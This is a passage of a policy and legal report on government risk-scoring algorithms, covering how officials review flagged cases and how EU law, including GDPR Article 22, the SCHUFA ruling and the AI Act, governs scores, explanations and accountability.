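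The commission considers profiling less risky when the city wants to help the people selected to correct mistakes than when it treats them as suspects. For that, the city would need not just a friendlier letter but also leniency about errors and staff trained to help.

De Zwart would use an algorithm for a different purpose. He asked why Amsterdam does not build one to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. A wrong flag from such an algorithm would usually mean an unnecessary offer of help, as long as the city did not pass the information to its fraud investigators. Amnesty's proposed ban would not obviously prevent this use, because it concerns predictions that somebody will break a rule.

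## Experiments on how officials use scores

Amsterdam showed its officials why Smart Check had flagged an application, while the Benefits service hid the score from its reviewers. Which approach is better depends on what officials do with the information. Experiments with invented cases and studies of real decisions show that officials often disagree with a score but are much less reliable at spotting which scores are wrong.

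### Following a computer's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when available information should cast doubt on it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error that result. An official makes an omission error by overlooking a false claim because the system did not flag it, and a commission error by stopping a correct payment because the system flagged it. People can also show the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, when they ignore useful advice after seeing the computer make a mistake.

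Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from pilots and medical staff. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this bias in public administration, in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert in either the first experiment, which had 605 participants, or the second, which had 904.

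This result offers limited reassurance because the comparison measures whether people trust a computer more than an expert, and they may trust both too much. A reviewer who believed every prediction would show no automation bias in this design and would miss every error. Participants also dealt with the advice only briefly, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that officials may become more deferential as they get used to it.

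The second experiment also tested for selective adherence, people's tendency to follow advice when it fits what they already believe, including stereotypes. The researchers varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

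In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants did a similar task shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. They showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the participants' occupation had changed as well as the timing, so the experiment cannot show which explains the result. Civil servants may also be more careful in a survey about a fictional teacher than when they are busy with real files.

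In *‘Just like I thought’*, researchers gave Dutch police officers a realistic imitation of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. Officers who do this may reject bad recommendations, but they may also reject good ones that contradict a prejudice.

Studies of American judges suggest this also happens in real decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research from Kentucky, where judges who received risk scores for defendants awaiting trial were more likely to override a low or moderate score if the defendant was Black. In Maryland, where officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence, judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences.

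### Whether explanations and experience help

Officials should notice a wrong recommendation more easily if they can see the reasons for it. *Will Algorithms Blind People?* (Janssen, Hartog and colleagues, 2020) tested this with applications for asylum and residence permits, using rules and cases from the Dutch immigration service. Participants decided some cases without help, some with advice from a system of written rules, and some with advice from a machine learning model. The researchers made sure that some of the advice was wrong.

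Participants could trace the rule system's advice to the rules behind it, but the model gave only a recommendation and a level of certainty. Suppose both wrongly recommend rejecting a worker's application. If the rule system's reason is that her income is too low, a reviewer can check that against her payslips, whereas a certainty of 85 per cent from the model gives the reviewer nothing specific to check.

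In an experiment by Janssen and colleagues, participants made more correct decisions with an algorithm than without one. Explainable advice combined with experience helped them detect wrong recommendations, but even experienced participants missed some. The researchers conclude that being able to trace a decision is not enough to prevent mistakes.

The experiment has two important limits. The rule system and the model differed in how they worked as well as in the quality of their explanations, so the explanations may not account for the whole difference in results. The researchers also used only cases with uncontested outcomes, because they needed to know the right answer. Disputed cases, where a reviewer's judgement matters most, are probably harder.

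The police experiment found no effect of explanations on trust. This does not contradict the immigration result, because trusting a system is different from spotting its errors. An explanation helps most when the reader has something to compare it with, such as a payslip, and knows enough to notice a mismatch.

Training may help too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the United States Military Academy with the general public and found the academy group less prone to automation bias. The researchers credit training in decision-making and in AI. But people who enter a military academy differ from the public in many other ways, and a military scenario is very different from work in a benefits office. The researchers also warn that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion. A course that only warns officials about computer errors could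 therefore teach them to ignore good advice from computers.

### When the displayed score was wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed researchers to study how officials used wrong scores in real cases. Staff at the county's child welfare hotline decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that turns hundreds of items from public records into a score from 1 to 20. The score estimates the risk that somebody will report the child again or that the authorities will remove the child from home.

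If the estimated risk of removal was 18 or higher, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in". Hotline workers could still decide against an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval.

The county later discovered that the tool had calculated some scores from wrong data. Some database searches had returned zero when they should have found something, such as an earlier contact with public services. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, including a period before the tool was in use, for comparison. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate.

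| Reports, by the score workers saw | Share investigated |
|---|---:|
| All "mandatory" cases | 66% |
| Cases labelled "mandatory" only because of a wrong score | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that should have been higher | Almost 60% |
| Other scores of 11 to 15 | About 30% |

Workers were especially good at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated twice as many of those that should have scored higher as of the others. The visits that followed support their judgement, since social workers offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated cases in that range.

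Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. Outside the highest range, they investigated overestimated cases about as often as correctly scored ones. They also investigated 57% of the cases wrongly labeled "mandatory". Some of those investigations may have been justified, because the score was only one of the things workers had to consider.

The tool did influence the workers. Before its introduction, they investigated 58 per cent of the reports that would have been "mandatory", and afterwards they investigated 71 per cent of the "mandatory" reports. The overall share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45 per cent, so they were mainly choosing different families.

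Hotline workers were well placed to catch errors. They heard what the caller said and could look up the family's records themselves, so they could find an earlier contact that the tool had counted as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues do not know whether people hired later would do as well.

The screen showed only the score, not the data behind it. If workers had seen a zero next to "earlier reports", they might have recognised the fault, or they might have trusted the zero and stopped opening the records. The study cannot show which would have happened because nobody varied what the screen displayed.

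The recalculated scores are also an imperfect standard. Some of the difference between the two scores came from what officials later learned about a family, for instance when they identified a different person as the suspected abuser. The researchers consider this less important than the database fault.

### Discounting a score and repairing the damage

An official can disregard a score without finding anything wrong with it. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, observed this in Douglas County, Colorado. The county randomly chose which teams could see a new risk score when they discussed reports of child maltreatment. The researchers analysed transcripts of 41 meetings, covering 207 reports.

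Caseworkers focused on very high and very low scores and mostly ignored those in the middle. When a score differed from their own view, they said the tool put too much weight on a family's past or on particular risk factors, and did not account for context. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a caseworker's decision, and they found no opposition to the tool in principle.

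The caseworkers had reason to be cautious, because even a child with the highest score, 20, had only a 35 per cent chance of removal from home within two years. For a child with a score below 9, the chance was less than 5 per cent. But we do not know whether caseworkers ignored the right scores, because no software fault revealed which ones were wrong. The meetings also took place soon after the county introduced the tool. Only some of the 207 reports went to teams that could see it, so the two changed decisions, though few, came from fewer than 207 opportunities.

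Poor tools also create work for the officials they are supposed to help. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) reports on two years of fieldwork at an American child welfare agency, where caseworkers collected information about families and entered it into several algorithms. When a tool worked badly, caseworkers had to restore the disrupted procedure and still reach a workable decision, which the researchers call repair work. They did this under pressure from the organisation, with little time and few resources.

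If a caseworker spends an hour getting around a bad recommendation, the agency can easily miss that work because the final file may look like a success for the tool. Saxena and Guha also describe a simple tool that did lead to better outcomes. It helped caseworkers apply what they knew about trauma, but the agency had to invest heavily to make it work.

They also cite research on the Allegheny tool in which workers reduced racial disparities by overriding its recommendations, although the county had introduced the tool partly to correct workers' biases. Workers were told so little about how the tool worked that they made a shared game of figuring it out. De-Arteaga and colleagues, using different data, found that the tool did not clearly widen or narrow racial differences in who was investigated. The evidence on the tool's fairness is therefore mixed.

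### When the score repeats the official's opinion

Comparing a score with an official's own judgement is useful only if the score does not already contain that judgement. In *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022) examined a risk assessment from Washington State that many other American states adopted. Caseworkers rate a family on a list of risk factors and separately write notes about the case. The researchers compared the ratings with the notes, using data from an earlier study of 2,000 cases.

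The ratings often disagreed with the notes. Where the notes described an unsafe home, the caseworker had recorded "no risk" for that factor in 31.5 per cent of cases. For economic hardship the figure was 27 per cent. Either record may have been wrong, and caseworkers may have written them at different times, so these figures are not error rates. But a model trained only on the ratings would miss much of what caseworkers knew.

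The parent's cooperation with the agency was one of the strongest predictors of the overall risk rating. The cooperation rating partly measures how well the parent and the caseworker got on. For example, a mother who distrusts the agency after an earlier dispute may refuse to answer questions. The caseworker rates her as uncooperative, which raises her score, and the high score then seems to confirm the caseworker's first impression. Rotterdam's model had the same weakness because it used caseworkers' opinions as inputs.

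Selective adherence makes this worse, because an official is most likely to accept a score that matches their own opinion, and a score built from that opinion will often match it. A second official who did not know the first one's ratings would be a better check.

### Why Polish job centres rarely changed a profile

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three profiles. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, the program gave each answer or personal detail between 0 and 8 points and calculated the profile from the total. The profile determined what help a person could apply for. People in the second profile had access to the widest range of services, such as training and subsidised jobs, while those in the third had access to far fewer. The German internet research institute HIIG puts 2 per cent of unemployed people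 in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third.

Job centre staff could change the profile, but early figures show they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. In a government evaluation reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed, so the low rate of changes doesn't necessarily show that staff trusted the computer.

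In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to find out why staff who were critical of the program so rarely overrode it. They point to unclear policy, electronic monitoring, how managers interpreted the rules, and working conditions. Some staff also worked around the program without openly correcting it.

The interview gave counsellors some discretion, because they asked open questions and then chose from a fixed list of answers. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 options, according to HIIG. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire from the unemployed person to prevent cheating.

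A woman might tell a counsellor that she cannot take a job because the first bus leaves too late and she has nobody to look after her daughter. The counsellor could record either transport or childcare as the main obstacle, and the two answers might carry different points. If the counsellor picks the answer that gives the woman access to training, the computer produces the profile the counsellor wanted. The statistics show no override, although the counsellor largely determined the result. The woman cannot object to the choice of answer because she has not seen the list of answers.

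A low override rate can therefore mean that the program is usually right, that staff defer to it, that they are afraid to contradict it, or that they have already influenced its result. Two job centres could each change 10 of 1,000 profiles. Staff at the first might have corrected all 10 of the program's mistakes, while staff at the second might have missed at least 190 out of 200.

To tell these situations apart, an agency could have a second counsellor interview a random sample of people without using the program, then compare the results. It could also check whether some counsellors choose particular answers unusually often. It would still need to interview staff, since counsellors who get around a rule will seldom write that down.

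*How context matters* (2025), a later article on the Polish system, groups the influences on oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. It criticises earlier research for concentrating on the limits of the human mind. The Polish evidence supports this criticism, because better reasoning skills would not have helped counsellors who saw the mistake but had good reasons not to correct it openly.

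### Whom citizens want an explanation from

Citizens seem to want the officials who use a system to answer for it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, gave participants short descriptions of government decisions supported by AI. They varied which of three parties gave an account of the decision and which of three received it. Participants considered people more legitimate account-givers than AI systems, and the officials who operated the system more legitimate than its developers. They considered citizens more legitimate recipients than political leaders or experts.

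An invented case can show whom people would accept as answerable, but not who could explain a particular score. In the Dutch service, that was an analyst rather than the reviewer. Citizens are also poorly placed to hold officials to account on their own. An official could therefore explain the decision to the citizen, with the developer's help if needed, and give the same explanation to a court or ombudsman if the citizen complains.

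### What a reviewer needs to correct a score

Many governments rely on human oversight to make algorithms safe. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that people often cannot do what these policies expect, and that the promise of oversight can then make a faulty system look acceptable. The Allegheny results are a partial exception, since they suggest that officials can correct some errors, but only under conditions that many agencies do not provide.

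The most basic thing a reviewer needs is information that does not come from the score. The hotline workers had the call and the original records. In Michigan, sending a case to an investigator helped little if the investigator relied on the same averaged wages as the computer. A reviewer should be able to open the original record, contact the person concerned and see when and where a fact was recorded. The reviewer can then use the reasons for a score to find the fact that needs checking.

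Reviewers also need time to use this information. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that complex tasks and time pressure made people rely more on automated advice. If an official must finish 40 files a day and needs half an hour to check one properly, the agency has in effect decided that most scores will go unchecked. An agency that saves money by using a model should therefore spend some of the savings on review.

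An official's authority over a result depends on more than whether the system lets them change it. Hotline workers in Allegheny needed permission to reject a "mandatory" case, and often got it. Polish counsellors were formally allowed to change a profile, but monitoring and management discouraged them from doing so. If officials must give a written reason only when they disagree with a score, agreeing is easier. An agency could ask for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, including those where the reviewer followed the score.

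Finally, reviewers need to learn whether their decisions were right. A hotline worker who sends somebody to a family can find out what the visit found, but may never learn what happened to a child whose case was closed. The random checks that the Dutch Ministry of Finance proposed for its training data would also give reviewers a fairer picture of their decisions. Somebody should also collect reviewers' corrections, because rejecting one wrong score does not fix the database fault that will produce the next one.

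Green wants agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. They could put known mistakes into some of the scores on closed files whose outcomes are well established, then count how many the reviewers find in a normal working day. Since the files are closed, no family would face an investigation or lose a payment because of the test.

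## European law on when a score counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 25 May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The most important exception for public authorities is that a national law can allow such decisions if it also protects the people concerned.

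The word "solely" creates a loophole, because an authority can argue that the human reviewer at the end of the process made the decision. The Benefits service could have defended its childcare model this way, because a reviewer judged the flagged files.

European privacy regulators have issued guidelines meant to stop organisations from having staff approve a computer's decisions without really reviewing them. Pels Rijcken's *Advies over geautomatiseerde selectietechniek* (2024), a legal opinion by the law firm that represents the Dutch state, summarises these guidelines. The reviewer must have the authority and skill to change the outcome, and must consider all the relevant information. Someone who always follows the computer's recommendation does not count as a reviewer.

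These guidelines do not help a parent if a reviewer examined her file properly but only after her payment was put on hold. Article 22 can help her only if the score or the flag itself counts as a decision.

### The SCHUFA ruling

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered a similar question about credit scores. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies these scores to businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she considered wrong.

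SCHUFA gave OQ her score and a rough outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its clients made the actual decisions. The privacy commissioner of the German state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to court in Wiesbaden. The court asked the CJEU whether SCHUFA's score was itself an automated decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU checked three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The court held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a probability. The second condition was met because SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. For the third, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The CJEU concluded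 that the score itself significantly affected OQ because the lender drew "strongly" on it.

SCHUFA had therefore made an automated decision, even though another company refused the loan. The judges worried that if only the refusal counted, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring under the rules for automated decisions, and the lender generally could not explain it because it did not have the information. The CJEU dealt with this commercial form of the problem of many hands by placing the duty to explain on the company that knew how the score was produced.

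The ruling also made clear that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it. SCHUFA could continue its scoring only if an exception covered it, and the CJEU left the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether German law provided one.

The result depends heavily on how lenders behave. A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, noted that it was less clear that a score can be a decision, and that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of lending practice. If a bank weighs the score against an applicant's payslips and often overrules it, the same score may fall outside Article 22. To settle the legal question, an authority therefore has to find out how its staff use the scores, as well as examine its model.

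### What an explanation must contain

Someone subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in a case brought after a phone company refused a woman known as CK a mobile contract costing €10 a month. The company refused because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had used an automated assessment to rate her a poor risk.

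Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed indicated very good credit, which did not fit the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company owed her a better explanation or at least a proper reason for withholding one. The ruling became final, but the company gave her nothing more, and the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. She sued again. A court-appointed expert thought she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and scores from the months before and after her own.

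The CJEU did not adopt that list in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and understandable, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The company must explain its model even if the model is complex. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. The court suggested that it may be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result.

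With such an explanation, the parent in the childcare example could see what had gone wrong without needing the whole scorecard. It could take two sentences: "The register puts your childcare centre 38 kilometres from your home. If the distance had been 2 kilometres, your score would have been 0.65 instead of 0.87."

She could find the wrong distance even without this right, because the GDPR also entitles people to see the personal data an organisation holds about them and check that it is correct, whether or not Article 22 applies. But a file with dozens of facts would not tell her that the distance had mattered. She can insist on an explanation under the CJEU's ruling only if the flag counts as a decision; otherwise she can insist only on a copy of her data.

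Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company making this argument must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not rule out access in advance whenever a trade secret is involved, as Austrian law did as a general rule. A supplier like the one in Houston could therefore not end a European case just by calling its method secret.

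This is a clear improvement on a system in which the company judges its own claim to secrecy. But CK's dispute was over a contract for €10 a month, and she was still in court more than five years after winning a final judgment. Few people would go that far to find out why an automated system rejected them. The ruling concerns trade secrets and other people's data, so it does not directly address the objection that a fraud suspect could use an explanation to avoid the next check.

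### Is a fraud flag a decision?

The Dutch tax administration and Benefits service may need a special law for their selection tools, depending on whether a score counts as a decision. An exemption in Dutch law allows authorities to make automated decisions in the public interest, such as adjusting a student grant when a parent's income changes. It does not cover decisions based on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict something about an individual.

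In *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, distinguishes applying the law from profiling. An agency is applying the law if it selects everyone above a certain amount because a different legal rate applies, but it is profiling if it selects the same people because it assumes they often make mistakes. Pels Rijcken added that even ten profiling rules among a thousand would make the whole selection system a form of profiling.

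After the SCHUFA ruling, the Ministry of Finance asked the law firm and the data protection authority about its selection tools. They agreed that selecting files by computer for manual checks can be a decision based on profiling, but disagreed about whether that decision usually affects people enough for Article 22 to apply.

The law firm Pels Rijcken thought that being selected for a check very probably affects a person significantly. A selected person may have to provide more documents and wait longer for a decision. A check is more likely to uncover other mistakes and may lead to further checks in later years. The firm also relied on an Amsterdam appeal judgment about drivers for the taxi platform Ola, which scored them for the probability of fraud. Although Ola used the score only internally, the court found that it significantly affected the drivers because further action against them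 depended on it. One driver had struggled to get a suspicion erased.

There are reasonable arguments against counting a flag as a decision, some of which the firm listed itself. A flag does not determine the outcome of the check, and the authority may check anyone's file by hand. A broad interpretation might also have the awkward result of requiring separate legislation for a tool that offers people help, since the firm believed that favourable effects count too. But passing a law would force parliament to discuss the tool before officials use it, which did not happen with the childcare model.

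The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens set a higher threshold. It did not consider the time and effort of an ordinary check, or a later tax assessment, significant. Nor did it count a greater chance that the authority will discover a mistake, because everyone who applies for money has to expect a check. But the effect can be significant if the flag leads to repeated investigations or a much higher risk of serious consequences, or if the authority automatically stores the flag or shares it with others. By this standard, a selected tax return that automatically led to an entry in the fraud register FSV would have raised a serious problem.

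The authority was advising on tax returns and did not discuss benefits that an agency withholds during a check. Delayed payments are a harder case. Suppose a new applicant with a low income has a childcare bill of €1,000 a month and is entitled to €900 in benefit. If the Benefits service takes two months to check her file, she has to cover €1,800 herself, which she may not have. By the time the benefit arrives, she may have borrowed money or given up her childcare place.

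The table below is a rough assessment of how the two opinions would apply to benefits. Judges have not settled these situations.

| What happens because of the flag | Is the effect significant? |
|---|---|
| A reviewer checks the file while the full payments continue | Probably not |
| The parent keeps her old benefit but waits for an increase | Depends on the amount, the delay and her income |
| A new applicant receives nothing for a month or more | Probably |
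| The flag automatically leads to intensive checks every year | Very likely |
| The flag alone triggers an unannounced home visit | Very likely |

The better view is that a flag that delays payment falls under Article 22, even if the reviewer later makes a careful and independent decision about the benefit. The service could object that it needs time to check applications and that the law does not promise anyone immediate payment. That would be a good answer if everyone waited equally long, but here the flag determined who had to wait, and the wait began before an official had looked at the file. A delay that leaves someone unable to pay for childcare is also more serious than a late tax assessment. The GDPR applied only during the last year and a half of the childcare model's use, however, so Article 22 could not have helped people whose applications were flagged and delayed before then.

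### The Dutch regulator's conditions for selection tools

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens did not conclude that authorities may use any tool whose effects are minor. They may select files without a special law only if they meet five conditions:

- They have investigated the risk of discrimination and dealt with it beforehand.
- They check regularly whether the tool discriminates in practice.
- The selection has consequences for the person only after meaningful human intervention.
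- The selection does not automatically have other significant effects.
- The person can find out about the selection.

The third condition is difficult to combine with blind review. The regulator says the official must understand how the selection rule works and how it influences the final decision. Otherwise the official cannot judge whether the selection was justified in this case. The reviewers at the Benefits service could not make that judgment. Showing them the reasons after they had judged the file would have fitted the condition much better, provided the parent's money was not already on hold.

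On the last condition, the regulator wanted authorities to tell people why they were selected. Authorities could wait until they announced the final decision, but no longer, if an earlier explanation would seriously undermine the check. Parliament can pass a law that limits how much detail fraud investigators have to give, but the regulator knew of no such law. It also rejected selection rules that nobody can test, such as the weights in a neural network, because a person who suspects discrimination would have no way to prove it.

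The Dutch government largely adopted this approach. It accepted in a letter that, after SCHUFA, preparatory steps can count as automated decisions (Tweede Kamer, 2025). But the department for Digitalisering en Overheidsorganisatie (2025) wrote that selection followed by human intervention falls outside the prohibition if authorities meet the conditions. The government also acknowledged in parliamentary answers that the standards for such selection were not yet settled (Tweede Kamer, 2025).

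The regulator had not examined any particular tool when it gave its advice. In August 2025 it urged the tax administration to submit a plan by 1 December for testing its selection tools against these requirements (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025). The request came almost two years after the SCHUFA ruling.

### The British visa streaming tool

Unlike the Dutch reviewers, British visa officials saw a rating. According to campaigners cited in Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020), a Home Office "streaming tool" rated every visa application red, amber or green from at least 2015. Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm* reports the campaigners' claim that green applications were fast-tracked and red ones got the most intensive checks. Officials still decided whether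 to grant the visa.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court in June 2020 with help from the legal organisation Foxglove. It argued that the tool discriminated by nationality and was irrational, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). The irrationality argument, as the charity's barristers describe it in Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), was that applicants from "suspect" countries were more likely to be refused, and the Home Office then used the refusals to justify keeping those countries on its list. The charity also argued that the rating encouraged officials to look for reasons to confirm it.

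The Home Office stopped using the tool on 7 August 2020 and promised to redesign the process. *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* (Trendall, 2020) reported that the department did so without a court ruling. The challenge succeeded in practice, but no court ruled on whether a red rating was a decision.

Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, a court would have needed to know how strongly officials relied on the colour. Comparing similar applications with different ratings would have been a better test than the refusal rate for red applications, which might have been high because the tool identified weak applications correctly. If officials refused red applications far more often than similar ones with other ratings, the rating would have looked much like a credit score that a bank follows. If they did not, the applicant might still have complained about a long wait, like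 the Dutch parent.

Blind review would have removed most of the colour's influence but left the wait in place. An authority that wants to keep its flags outside Article 22 has to deal with both.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, imposes duties on the organisations that make and use "high-risk" systems. These include systems that authorities use to assess whether people are entitled to essential public benefits, or to grant, reduce, stop or reclaim those benefits. The Act calls the organisation that develops a system the provider and the one that uses it the deployer, so a company that supplies scoring software is normally the provider and the benefits agency is the deployer. An agency that builds its own model, as the Dutch Benefits service did, has both sets of duties.

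The table shows who owes what under the text adopted in 2024.

| Duty | Provider | Authority using the system |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Design the system to record events automatically, and keep the logs it controls | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Information for the user | Give the authority instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and how to interpret results | Follow the instructions |
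| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Appoint trained staff with the authority to do so |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | None | Assess the risks to people before first use and report the results to the regulator |
| Registration | Register the system in an EU database | Register that it uses the system |
| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | None | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision to the person affected |

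The "user" who receives the instructions is the authority, not the citizen. The authority must separately tell people that it uses a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them. Most of these duties help regulators and staff more than someone with a disputed payment. Logs can show what score a parent received, but six months is short when many benefit disputes last years. Oversight staff may also miss errors, as officials did in the experiments.

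Article 86 is more useful to the parent because it does not contain the word "solely". A person can ask for an explanation even if an official made the final decision, as long as the authority based it on the system's output. The decision must also have had legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article therefore covers cases where a reviewer sees a score and takes it into account. It is less certain to help after a blind review, because the authority can say the reviewer relied only on the documents. The parent would then have to argue that withholding her money was itself a decision based on the score.

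The Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, because it does not count such software as AI. The Dutch rent benefit model that selects applications by a list of unusual signs is probably not AI in this sense, and Michigan's MiDAS may not be either. The GDPR, however, applies to both simple rules and complicated models if they process personal data.

An authority might also argue that its tool is not on the Act's high-risk list, because it only chooses files to check, based on the chance of an error, and leaves the reviewer to assess entitlement. This argument is weak when a high score stops a payment, but the Act's wording does not rule it out. The Act also exempts some listed systems that perform preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people, which makes the exemption hard to use for a fraud score.

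This scheme largely leaves out the organisations that supply the data. The authority must make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, but an agency that only keeps a register is neither the provider nor the deployer of the model that uses it. The GDPR still requires that agency to keep personal data accurate, so the keeper of the childcare register cannot disclaim responsibility for an outdated address.

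### What applies in December 2026

The duties for high-risk systems in public benefits do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but less than two weeks before that date the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that delayed them. The law took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for access to essential services and other sensitive uses, according to the law firm Heuking (2026). For high-risk systems built into products, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

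The postponement covers the logging, information, oversight and impact assessment duties. Registration and the Article 86 right to an explanation are in other parts of the Act, so a citizen might argue that her right began in August 2026 as planned. She would probably lose, because the right concerns high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until the new date. The wait may be even longer for systems already in use, because the 2024 text gave public authorities until August 2030 to make them comply.

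Other parts of the Act already apply, including a ban since February 2025 on certain forms of "social scoring". The ban covers organisations that rate people on their behaviour or personal characteristics over time and then treat them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did. A score that uses benefit records to check benefit applications would not usually fall under the ban, but one that penalised applicants for unrelated behaviour might.

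The July law did not amend Article 22. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the law's full title, which lists the AI Act and two product safety regulations but not the GDPR. The European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in November 2025, but in a separate bill that needs its own approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

A parent flagged today therefore has to rely on the GDPR and national administrative law. She can ask for her data and have a wrong address corrected. She can also demand an explanation of the score if the flag counts as an automated decision, but she may have to go to court to establish that it does.

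## Who should answer for a flagged citizen

A citizen who wins the right to an explanation still needs somebody to give it, correct the mistake and make up for the harm. The reviewer, the agency, the supplier, the data source and the minister can each do something different for her.

| Party | Can it explain the flag? | Can it change the outcome? | What consequences can it bear? |
|---|---|---|---|
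| Reviewer | Only if the agency shows the reasons | Can clear the file, but not alter the model or the register | Discipline, but hardly compensation |
| Agency | Yes, if it kept the data and knows the method | Yes | Court orders, damages and fines, paid with public money |
| Supplier | Knows the method, but often not the citizen's situation | Can repair the software, but not decide the case | Damages and lost contracts |
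| Data source | Knows where its own facts came from, but not what they did to the score | Can correct the facts | Few, unless a regulator steps in |
| Minister | Can defend the policy, but not an individual score | Can stop the system | Loss of office |

### The reviewer

The reviewer is often the only official who reads a citizen's file, and may be the only one the citizen speaks to. That is a good reason to hold reviewers personally responsible. A doctor remains answerable for a diagnosis even if a laboratory supplied the test results. Officials are also more likely to check a decision if they have to defend it under their own name. If reviewers were not responsible, they could answer every complaint by blaming the computer.

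Article 14 of Italy's 2025 law on artificial intelligence, published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale, allows public bodies to use AI only to support decisions, and makes the person who takes each decision solely responsible for it. Public bodies must also let people find out how the AI works, keep its use traceable and train their staff, but they get no extra money for this. An official could be solely responsible for a decision she had no time or training to check.

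In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how a human operator with little control over a system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators estimated it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error. The operators had made mistakes, as Elish acknowledges, but other people had designed the control room, and the plant's managers had kept the reactor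 running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

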